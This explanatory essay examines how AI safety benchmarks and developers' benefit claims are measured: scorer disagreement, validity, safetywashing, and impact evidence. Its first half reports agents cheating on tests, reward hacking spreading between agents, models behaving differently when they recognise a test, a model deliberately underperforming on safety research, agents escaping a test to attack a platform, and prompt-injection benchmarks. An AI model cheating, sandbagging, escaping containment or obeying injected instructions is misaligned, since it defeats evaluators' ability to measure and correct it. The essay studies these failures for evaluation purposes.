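Models can rank differently on different components of trustworthiness. Faisal reports that Google's newest models are among the strongest on Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Anyone who wants a single trustworthiness score therefore has to decide how much each component counts.

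In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several agent benchmarks on models released in 2024 and 2025. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists hidden instructions, and AgentHarm tests whether it avoids carrying out harmful tasks. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The last two columns combine the two scores with different weights.

| Model | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | Equal weights | AgentHarm counts 75% |
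|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

GPT-4o ranks first with equal weights, but Llama ranks first once AgentHarm counts for more than 58% of the total. A firm whose agent reads emails from strangers has good reason to emphasise InjecAgent, while one that lets anonymous members of the public instruct its agent might emphasise AgentHarm.

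Llama's AgentHarm score of 0.89 may also overstate its safety. The score is one minus the share of a harmful task that the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B was a weak model that scored 30% on a science test where guessing would score about 25%. Some of its apparent safety may have come from incompetence, and a more capable successor would lose that protection.

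### Who marks the answers

A benchmark's score also depends on the rule for marking answers, and in large tests another AI model usually does the marking. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five benchmarks that all draw their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. They gave every benchmark's prompts to 13 open models and had all five benchmarks' scorers mark the same answers. These are the results for the prompts from ForbiddenQuestions, one of the five benchmarks.

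| Scorer | What it looks for | Answers marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer, not a refusal | about 45% |
| HarmEval | An ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Strong compliance that violates policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

The models behaved identically in every row. The scorers define "unsafe" differently, and each definition can be useful. A bomb disposal officer might care only about specific details, while a school might not want a chatbot to engage with the question at all. But readers can't interpret a headline that a model is "12% unsafe" without knowing which definition the scorer used.

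Changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the prompts did, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat this as suggestive because they had only 13 models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks across combinations of scorer and prompts. Those in the middle moved more, and one model adapted for finance ranged across nine places. A buyer choosing between two middling models should check whether their order changes with a different scorer.

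Marking an agent's conduct is harder still, because a cheat may be a single command in a very long record. HackBench, a benchmark from Meta, tests whether AI models can find such commands. Its 169 records are typically more than a million characters long and contain an average of 264 commands, usually only one of which is a cheat. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of flagged commands that were cheats with the share of cheats that the model flagged. Most of the other models scored below 53. Identifying the exact command is harder than judging whether a record contains any cheating, so AI markers are probably better at the easier task than these scores suggest.

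A marker that misses cheats makes the measured cheating rate too low. If it catches 70% of cheating runs and never accuses an honest one, a true rate of 10% will appear as 7%. The AI Security Institute therefore presents its figures as lower bounds. When NIST analyzed old test records, it had people confirm each successful cheat it reported, but still warned that the figures showed what its tool had detected, not how any model behaves in absolute terms. The bias could also change how models rank, because a marker will miss subtle cheating more often than clumsy cheating.

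*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent has used one. This should be more reliable than reading records of what the agent did, although the agent may also find a loophole that nobody planted.

### Seven kinds of validity

A perfectly reliable marker could still measure the wrong thing. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of software that US healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs, assuming that people who need more care cost more. But Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs because they had different access to care. Only 18% of the patients one such system picked were Black. An engineer who checked only whether the software predicted costs accurately might have found nothing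 wrong.

Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven kinds and treat each as a matter of degree. The last column of the table shows how each kind applies to Gray Swan's cheating benchmark.

| Validity | What it asks | The cheating benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Yes: newer Claude and Gemini models cheat less than older ones |
| Content | Does the test cover all of the quality, and only that quality? | It covers several forms of cheating, but deleting a colleague's file could be carelessness |
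| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other sound measures of the same quality? | Needs the same models in other cheating tests |
| Discriminant | Do the scores avoid tracking qualities they shouldn't? | Needs a comparison with general capability |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict relevant facts outside the test? | Needs records of cheating in real use |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit well-supported theories about the quality? | Models that cheat more should show other misconduct too, if cheating generalises as Anthropic's research suggests |
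| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Buyers may choose better, and developers may train for the test |

Gray Swan's results don't conflict with the British institute's, although Gray Swan rates OpenAI's and Anthropic's models best and the institute caught models from both companies cheating. The two organisations used different tasks, and even a model that cheats in only 0.8% of runs will be caught if the tester runs it often enough. A proper check of convergent validity would require putting the same models through both tests and comparing the rankings.

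Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran a check of this sort on their five benchmarks. They reasoned that two benchmarks' rankings for fraud, for example, should be more alike than one benchmark's rankings for fraud and for privacy. Only four of ten categories of harm passed. The benchmarks' rankings agreed fairly well for concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate, where whether an answer is harmful depends more on context. So a developer's claim that its model "protects privacy" needs more explanation than a claim that it refuses to help with fraud.

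Predictive validity is the hardest kind to establish, because it requires evidence from ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, 217 of which its automatic classifier labelled as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and even verified counts would not show how often a model cheats, because a model with ten times as many users will attract roughly ten times as many complaints at the same rate of cheating. To test Gray Swan's scores, someone would need the number of incidents for each model and the number of tasks it had done, and developers hold most of that information.

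Benchmark designers often skip such checks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Most defined the quality they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

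The review's percentages are approximate. Two experts read each of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, about the same as the scorers' agreement in the study of the White House commitments. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, and only 8% of the benchmarks were about alignment, the category that includes harmlessness. But Bean and colleagues' advice suits tests of trustworthiness well, particularly their recommendation to measure the parts of a composite quality separately.

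### Safety scores that track capability

Some safety scores rise whenever developers build a more capable model, even without any work on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is. They first gave each model a capability score based on tests of subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. To calculate it, they rescaled each test's results to have the same average and spread, then took the weighted sum that varied most across the models (the first principal component). This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models.

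They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two lists rank five models in the same order except that the top two are swapped, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. ρ ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed orders.

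| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

TruthfulQA scores correlated with general capability at about 0.81, about as closely as the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admissions exams, correlate with each other. Ren, Basart and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains on such a benchmark as progress on safety. Sycophancy, by contrast, got worse as the models became more capable, so a developer would have had to do something besides building a stronger model to improve its sycophancy score.

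A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. Competence is one of O'Neill's standards of trustworthiness, and a patient is safer with a system that makes fewer mistakes, however the developer achieved that. But the finding undermines the claim that a higher score shows the developer's safety work succeeded. A low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good, since random scores would also have a correlation of about zero.

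The models in that study are now old, but later research has developed the argument. Several of the same researchers later built MASK and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, which suggests that honesty tests can avoid the problem. Wang, Han and colleagues found that the correlation between safety scores and general knowledge can depend on how the safety test is scored. In R-Judge, models judge whether records of agents' behaviour are safe or unsafe. When the researchers averaged each model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, the correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71. It fell to 0.16 when they scored the same answers by the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe.

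R-Judge's official measure, F1, is also flawed, because it can score a program that always answers "unsafe" above models that can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Such a program scores 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. With π at 52.7%, it scores 0.69, which beats five of the 21 models tested. A buyer who picked the highest score might therefore choose a system that labels every record unsafe. Testers can guard against this by publishing the score of a program that always gives the same answer.

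### When the test differs from the job

A test score predicts how a system will behave in real use only if the system behaves the same way when tested. A model that can recognise tests may behave differently in them. Suppose a model identifies 60% of a benchmark's scenarios as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but cheats in 10% of the rest. The benchmark would show a cheating rate of 4%, but the rate would be 10% in real work that the model doesn't classify as a test. Running the benchmark a thousand more times would make testers more confident in the 4% figure without bringing it closer to the real rate.

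A test could also exaggerate the danger. A model might delete a file because it had worked out that the file was fake and nobody would miss it. In either case, the score measures how the model behaves when it thinks someone is testing it. Testers can reduce the problem by making scenarios resemble real work and checking the results against records of actual use.

A model may also do worse work than it is capable of and not disclose this. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had done this on some safety research tasks. A low score normally suggests that a model can't do something, but if the model is deliberately underperforming, the score is only a lower bound on its ability. This matters most when a developer cites poor results as evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous. In ordinary use, a client may accept weak work as the best available.

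A single test of competence can't show whether a model is withholding effort, because low effort and low ability produce the same result. Testers can give the model equally difficult tasks with different stated purposes and see whether the quality of its work changes. They should not score an open refusal below a poor attempt, since a client who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere.

A model that behaves consistently on its own may behave differently among other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A firm that plans to run agents in teams should therefore test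 them in teams, because an agent's good score when working alone may be weak evidence of how it will behave in a team.

### What a good score supports

A good score is evidence only that the tested version of a model, with the tools and instructions it was given, rarely fails in similar scenarios, as judged by the test's marking rule. If a model never cheats in *n* independent runs, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 125 runs, that limit is 2.4%, or up to 240 cheats a day at a firm that gives its agents 10,000 tasks daily. Repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent, so the true limit is higher.

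The risk also depends on how many times an attacker tries. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons failed in 1.4% of single attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51). A bad score is in some ways more informative than a good one, because cheating in half of its runs shows that a model will cheat, but a model that never cheats in a test might still do so in situations the test didn't include.

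None of these figures is a score for the developer. Google DeepMind's models appear in the cheating table at 8.0%, 18.6% and 62.8%. Averaging them would require weighting each model by its share of customers' tasks. If customers gave 80% of their tasks to Gemini 3.8 Flash and 20% to Gemini 4 Neon, the combined rate would be about 52%. With those shares reversed, it would be about 19%. Google knows the real shares, but readers of the tracker don't.

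A weighted average would still describe products, but most of developers' promises are about their own conduct. OpenAI has the best score for avoiding cheating, yet in July 2026 its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A later model's good results don't show whether OpenAI had taken adequate precautions, which depends on its staff and procedures. Conversely, a developer might find that its new model cheats, publish the finding and delay the launch. The model would deserve its bad score, even though the developer had been honest against its own interests.

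## Measuring whether AI does good

Charity evaluators separate what a programme spends from what it achieves. This distinction also helps in assessing AI developers' claims to benefit humanity, because their evidence ranges from pledges of money to changes in people's lives. An evaluator can rank this evidence on four levels. Suppose a company gives schools a free AI reading tutor.

| Rung | What it covers | The reading tutor |
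|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money, shares, staff or products committed | $2 million of free accounts |
| Outputs | What the product did, or what people did with it | Pupils complete 400,000 lessons |
| Outcomes | Changes in people's lives | Reading scores rise by 8 points in a year |
| Net benefit | Outcomes compared with the counterfactual, minus harms | Scores rise by 3 points more than in similar schools without the tutor, but pupils get less time with their teachers |

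Children's reading improves every year, so most of the 8-point rise would have happened without the tutor. Anyone judging the tutor only by its 400,000 lessons has to assume that the pupils learned something from them that they would not have learned anyway.

Developers mostly report inputs and outputs, partly out of vanity and partly because that is the data they have. Their own records show what they spent and how often people used their products, but schools, hospitals and employers hold most of the evidence about outcomes.

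### Anthropic's account of its own benefit

Anthropic plans to publish a Public Benefit Report every year (company law requires some account of this kind). The 2026 edition assesses the company's progress on the five pillars into which it divides its charter. Anthropic's summary page for the pillars gives no numbers, dates or named indicators, so the third column of this table lists measures that an outsider could try.

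| Pillar | Goal, in brief | Possible measure | Could one company achieve it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems of AI safety are solved | Developers can build and use powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm | Results of safety tests; serious incidents | Possibly, if it found the solutions |
| AI safety is a universal practice backed by law | Developers everywhere follow safe practices, and regulators enforce them | Share of developers under binding rules | No |
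| AI strengthens democracy and stability | Democracies lead in AI, and use it to serve the public and promote peace | Gap between the best models from democracies and from elsewhere | No |
| AI expands prosperity and flourishing | Unprecedented growth lets every person pursue a good life | Growth rates; incomes of the poorest | No |
| Everyone shares AI's benefits | Benefits reach people everywhere | Results by country and income group | No |

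The wording of the prosperity pillar comes closest to a test, since economists measure growth and "unprecedented" means faster than ever before. But growth could set a record while some people got poorer, and the goal mentions every person. For the democracy pillar, someone could measure democracies' lead in AI fairly well, but a lead is only a means to benefit, and a reader in Vietnam may doubt that an American lead is good for humanity.

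Four of the five goals depend on governments, rivals or the whole economy. If a dozen countries pass AI safety laws next year, Anthropic may have helped, made no difference, or lobbied to weaken them. A scorer should therefore record separately whether the world moved towards the goal and what Anthropic did to move it. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, concedes in the foreword that Anthropic directly controls some outcomes but needs partners for others.

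The foreword also contains the report's most quotable figures, which sit on different rungs.

| Figure in the foreword | Rung |
|---|---|
| More than 33,000 serious security flaws found in widely used software | Output |
| The World Health Organization's Africa office writes its Ebola situation report in under an hour, not up to a day | Output, with a before-and-after comparison |
| Clinic dashboards in Burkina Faso flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases | Output |
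| A worker in Colombia had time to cook with their mother | Outcome, for one person |
| 81,000 Claude users described what they want from AI | None: it helps in choosing what to measure |

The 33,000 flaws are impressive, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Suppose the software's maintainers fixed 60% of them, half the affected users updated in time, and attackers would otherwise have found one flaw in ten. Claude and the security staff directing it would then have prevented the equivalent of 990 exploitable flaws (33,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1). These percentages are invented, and the real ones could be much higher. Anthropic could get closer to measuring the outcome by publishing how many of the flaws now have fixes.

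The Ebola figure is better evidence in one respect, because it includes a comparison. But it measures how fast staff write a report, and a health minister would want to know whether faster reports led to faster vaccination.

In Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards. According to Anthropic, these showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762, under 30%, had given birth with a health worker present. The team is investigating why. The figure describes the clinics, not Claude's effect on them, but it would be a good baseline for measuring that effect. Suppose the aid workers gave dashboards to half the clinics a year before the rest. If attended births rose from 29% to 41% in the clinics with dashboards and from 29% to 36% in the others, the dashboards would account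 for about 5 of the 12 percentage points.

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to be interviewed by an AI, in 70 languages. *What 81,000 people want from AI* includes both happy and unhappy answers. A freelancer credited Claude with helping to find the right diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones, and a technical support specialist reported being laid off in May because the employer wanted to use AI instead. The sample of 81,000 is huge, but everyone in it used Claude and agreed to be interviewed by an AI. Inviting more users would still leave out people who had tried Claude and given up, or who had no internet connection.

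Anthropic chose the pillars, the figures and the definition of success, and titled the main part of the report "Our assessment". The report closes with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that Anthropic created to protect its mission and tried to keep free of any stake in its profits. The trustees' opinion should count for more than an employee's. But their commentary can't replace a check of the 33,000 figure, which would mean going through the list with the people who maintain the software.

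In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, worries that people inside the Silicon Valley "bubble" sincerely think their work is good for humanity but might not ask the right questions about how to measure it. An auditor could confirm every number in a report without noticing that an important one was missing. A simple safeguard would be to let people outside the company, such as nurses or laid-off support staff, choose some of the indicators before anyone collects the data.

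### Shares and grants

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board may add another 2% for every 50% the company's value rises above a set baseline. Possible uses include large donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

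The fund is an input, and much of it is still conditional. If the baseline is $1 trillion, the 5% stake would be worth $50 billion. If the company's value grew to $1.5 trillion, the stake would be worth $75 billion, or $105 billion if the board chose to add the extra 2%. A scorer should count the extra $30 billion only once the board has added it, and should count money as a benefit only once the fund has spent it on something that helped someone.

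Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes the fund as an entity within the company. Anthropic set it up as a wholly owned company rather than a charity so it could switch between forms of giving. But this structure means outsiders will depend largely on Anthropic to tell them where the money goes. US charities must file public tax returns, which let researchers track changes in OpenAI's mission statement year by year.

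Anthropic has also made smaller commitments. It has set aside $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the economy. According to Fortune (2026), its Claude Corps programme will pay its members and give at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each (at least $4 million in total), plus free Claude credits.

Free and discounted products are hard to value as inputs. If a charity gets credits with a list price of $300,000 that cost Anthropic $60,000 to provide, the company could honestly report either number. The charity may also become a paying customer later. Anthropic acknowledges that its discounts have both commercial and public value, and gives this as a reason for keeping them in the main business rather than the fund.

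OpenAI has a separate body for such work, the OpenAI Foundation, which is the nonprofit that controls the company and shares its mission. In March 2026 the foundation announced that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in four areas: curing diseases, jobs and the economy, AI resilience (preparing society for AI's risks) and community programmes. By the autumn its website listed three priority programmes. Jobs were no longer a separate one, though the foundation may have moved that work into the others.

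Part of the $1 billion counts towards an earlier commitment of $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that the foundation had not said how quickly it would grant the $25 billion. At $1 billion a year it would take 25 years, although the foundation plans to speed up. Because the pledge has no deadline, it is hard to break, so a scorer would do better to track how much the foundation pays out each year.

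OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that the foundation has already paid out $40.5 million in grants to 208 community organisations across the United States, an average of about $195,000 each. The foundation followed these with another $9.5 million and committed $50 million more for 2026. The first grants were unrestricted, so the organisations could spend them however they liked. Many charities prefer this because they know their own needs best, but it makes results harder to trace. If a youth club spends its grant on a new roof, the club may well be better off, but that would not be evidence about the benefits of AI.

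Some newer projects are well suited to measurement. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced work on AI forecasting for smallholder farmers. If the foundation can't reach every village at once, it could choose the first ones by lottery and compare their harvests with those of villages still waiting. That would be far more informative than counting the forecasts sent.

Even a perfect evaluation of these grants would leave out most of OpenAI's effect on the world. Brian Mittendorf, an Ohio State University professor quoted in ChatAI's *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants to Address AI’s Impact*, says people tend to focus on whether the wealth OpenAI creates serves a charitable purpose, but that it is equally important whether the product serves humanity. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so a small average harm or benefit per user could easily outweigh the effect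 of $1 billion in grants.

### A trial with a control group

Medicine has the best evidence that a particular AI product helps people, because doctors were running controlled trials long before AI products existed. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly divided about 106,000 women who came for breast cancer screening into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system rated each image's risk and marked suspicious areas, and usually only the riskiest images went to two radiologists.

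*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a trial in which screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Because people were randomly assigned to screening with AI or standard screening, the standard group shows what would have happened to the AI group without AI. This counterfactual is usually the hardest thing to find.

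| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The groups were almost the same size and should have started with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of those are probably dangerous cancers that AI caught early and that standard screening would have found in a later round or missed until they caused symptoms. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. If all 65 were harmless, the AI group's detection rate would be 273 out of 355, or 76.9%, still higher than the standard group's.

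That remaining advantage comes entirely from the drop from 93 to 82 in cancers found between screenings. This 12% difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. The trial gives strong evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers with less work, but only weak evidence so far that it reduces the number of cancers that screening misses. Finding out whether fewer women die will take years of follow-up.

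The trial also provides little evidence of good done by the developers whose promises are at issue, because it tested a specialised image reader, not a general model like Claude or ChatGPT. It compared AI with no AI, so it can't show how much any one company contributed if a rival's system would have done as well.

### More code, but not as much software

Output can grow much faster than the benefits people want from it. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads, a rough sign of demand for the software, did not rise to match.

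If coding activity rises from 100 to 280 while releases rise from 100 to 130, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before. A company that reported only the activity figure could still say that AI had nearly tripled programmers' output.

One likely explanation is that writing code is only part of making software. Suppose a release used to take ten weeks, of which programmers spent 3.6 writing code and 6.4 deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast, that part takes 1.3 weeks and the whole release takes 7.7, so the team can make 30% more releases in a year. Even if writing code took no time, the gain would be only 56%, because the other 6.4 weeks would remain.

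He and colleagues (2026) found a similar bottleneck in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes were probably not junk. But developers told to double their output can also split one change into two, and the number of changes doesn't show whether customers got anything better.

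The missing releases don't prove that AI's benefit disappeared. Programmers might have used the time they saved to fix security holes, write small tools for themselves or go home earlier. Evaluators could measure each of these outcomes, for example by asking programmers about their hours. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use AI across every sector of the economy, according to Anthropic's *Economics*. It is a good source on outputs, but evaluators need to pair it with evidence about outcomes like these.

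### Flourishing and loneliness

Well-being is the outcome closest to what developers promise, but it is harder to count than tumours or software releases. One approach is to test what chatbots say about it. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard et al., 2025) tested 28 models on 1,229 questions about seven parts of a good life, including relationships, health, money, character and faith. The best model scored 72 out of 100.

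The researchers combined the seven scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the seventh root. A model with 90 on six parts and 30 on the seventh would get 77, compared with 81 from an ordinary average, so high scores can't easily make up for one bad area. The list of seven parts is an objective list theory of well-being, and someone who thinks faith isn't part of a good life would want a different list.

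However good the list is, the test measures the quality of a chatbot's answers, not their effect on people's lives. A chatbot could give excellent advice about friendship to a man who reads it alone every evening and never phones a friend. To measure that effect, researchers have to study the people who use the chatbot.

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 404 Media reported the results in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). A third of respondents had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who didn't. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most users of AI companions must have had one too.

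The survey can't show that AI companions make young people lonely, because lonely people may be more likely to turn to AI in the first place. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 teenagers are lonely before they use a chatbot. Half of the lonely teenagers and a quarter of the other 800 then start using one as a friend. Of the 300 users, 100 (33%) are lonely, compared with 100 (14%) of the 700 non-users. Users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, even though the chatbots have had no effect on anyone's loneliness.

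Suppose the chatbots help, and 20 of the lonely users stop being lonely. That leaves 80 lonely users out of 300, or 27%, which is still nearly twice the rate among non-users. A survey could therefore find that users of a helpful product are lonelier than non-users. A harmful product that replaced evenings with friends could produce the same result. Something else, such as moving to a new town, might also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

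Surveying the same teenagers before and after they start using AI would help show whether any emotional or social problems came before the AI use or after it. Randomly assigning people to use AI is better still. Kirk and colleagues did this in a month-long chatbot trial and found no discernible effect on people's emotional or social health. That is reassuring about adults who use a chatbot for a few minutes a day, but less so about a fifteen-year-old who talks to an AI companion until two in the morning. It would be hard to justify a trial that assigned teenagers to do that.

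Developers could help without running such an experiment, because they know who uses their products and how much. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a dataset for outside researchers and a team that studies how Claude affects people's well-being, reasoning and relationships. The company has also launched a $5 million programme of grants for independent research on well-being. The grants are an input, but a useful one, because they fund people outside the company to look for outcomes it might not like.

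### Harms, and whether anyone could publish a net figure

A developer's benefits and harms often come from the same ability. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems, browsers and other software. The company also reports that in late 2025 it disrupted the first known cyber espionage campaign run largely by AI. Calculating the net benefit would require knowing how much damage the discoveries prevented and how much the spies caused, including in campaigns that nobody noticed.

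No leading developer publishes a figure for its net benefit. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's judgment of its own models. According to Webull, an investment platform, the company disclosed several lapses in its safety processes but concluded that the models still passed its "societal cost-benefit test" because the benefits of using them outweighed the risks it had identified. Without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the models passed easily or barely.

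Measuring whether AI does good is difficult partly because the harms often fall on people who have no dealings with the developer. When an employer replaces a support specialist with AI, the developer sees a new customer, but the specialist's lost wages don't appear in any usage data. A developer's lawyers would presumably also oppose publishing an estimate of how many people it had harmed.

Surveys don't solve the problem of combining AI's benefits and harms into a single measure. Anthropic asked Americans to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing disease. It also asked them to mark every harm that concerned them from a list of 20. Because people could pick only three hopes but any number of harms, the percentages for harms would tend to be higher even if the public were equally hopeful and afraid, so subtracting one set from the other would produce a meaningless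 number.

Economists have begun to measure AI's benefits. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98 a month, which comes to roughly $97 billion a year for about 82 million users. This figure estimates what people gain beyond what they pay, but it treats benefit as whatever people are willing to pay for, leaves out everyone except users, and covers all generative AI together. Someone who would want $98 to give up every chatbot might switch from ChatGPT to Claude for nothing, so estimating each company's contribution would require a different survey question.

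The worst harms are the hardest to include in an estimate of net benefit. Suppose a new model brings $10 billion of benefit after subtracting every ordinary harm, but releasing it slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. If the added chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the release is clearly worthwhile. If it is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $100 billion, ten times the benefit. The release breaks even at one in 10,000, and nobody can measure probabilities that small for an event that has never happened.

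A single figure for a whole company's benefits minus its harms would mostly reflect a guess about the probability of catastrophe. But a developer could publish an honest estimate for one product in one use, such as a medical assistant in a group of clinics, using a control group and counting wrong advice as well as right. For the company as a whole, it could list benefits and harms side by side, give a range for each, and state the probability of catastrophe at which its overall verdict would change. Critics who thought the risk was higher would then know which number they were disputing.

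## What happens to promises that nobody enforces

Even when an evaluator shows that a developer has broken a promise, nothing may happen, because most such promises carry no penalty. Some scholars think they are close to worthless, while others think they influence companies even without enforcement. AI developers have been making detailed promises for only a few years, so much of the best evidence comes from chemical plants, large American companies and an experiment on programmers.

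### The case against voluntary principles

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compares AI development with medicine. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many resembled the principles of medical ethics. But medical principles rely on institutions that AI lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and their profession has had centuries to work out what that aim requires in particular cases. A patient can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. Programmers mostly don't need a licence, so one whose professional association expels them can keep working.

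Shared principles can also hide disagreement. A bank might call its lending software fair because the software approves equal shares of men and women, or because it applies the same cut-off to everyone. Often the software can't do both. Mittelstadt concludes that developers give up nothing by signing up to vague principles and can improve their reputations immediately. Without penalties for breaking them, the principles may give the public "false assurances".

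Munn (2022) argues in *The uselessness of AI ethics* that a company can define a word like "justice" to fit a product it has already planned, and that engineers train and work in places that mostly ignore ethics. Nothing happens to a company that violates its principles. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its projects against its AI principles, but gave the council no power to stop them. Munn also cites interviews at five companies developing AI, where everyone interviewed agreed that ethics was important but said their development work did not take it into account. He thinks the principles also do harm, because they use up money and attention that could go to better things, such as auditing.

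### What a promise can do without a penalty

Auditors need a standard, and a company's own principles can supply one. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that AI principles are vague but proposes using them as a "North Star" for internal audits. The auditors would work out how a product could fail each principle and check for those failures before launch. If a company has promised to avoid unfair bias, for example, a product manager would find it harder to refuse when an auditor asks for a speech recogniser's error rate for each accent.

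Promises can also help staff to object, because employees can't report a violation of a policy that doesn't exist. In March 2026 Anthropic posted new rules for employees who think the company is violating its safety framework. The rules give them more ways to report a violation and a way to raise a question informally. Figures on how often staff use these channels, and what changes as a result, would show whether they work.

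A promise may also be evidence that whoever makes it is sincere. Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, argue this about chief executives who publicly endorse social aims. An executive who later acts against those aims risks public shaming and a reputation for dishonesty. Insincere executives are more likely to act against the aims, so on average they risk more by endorsing them and should be less likely to do so.

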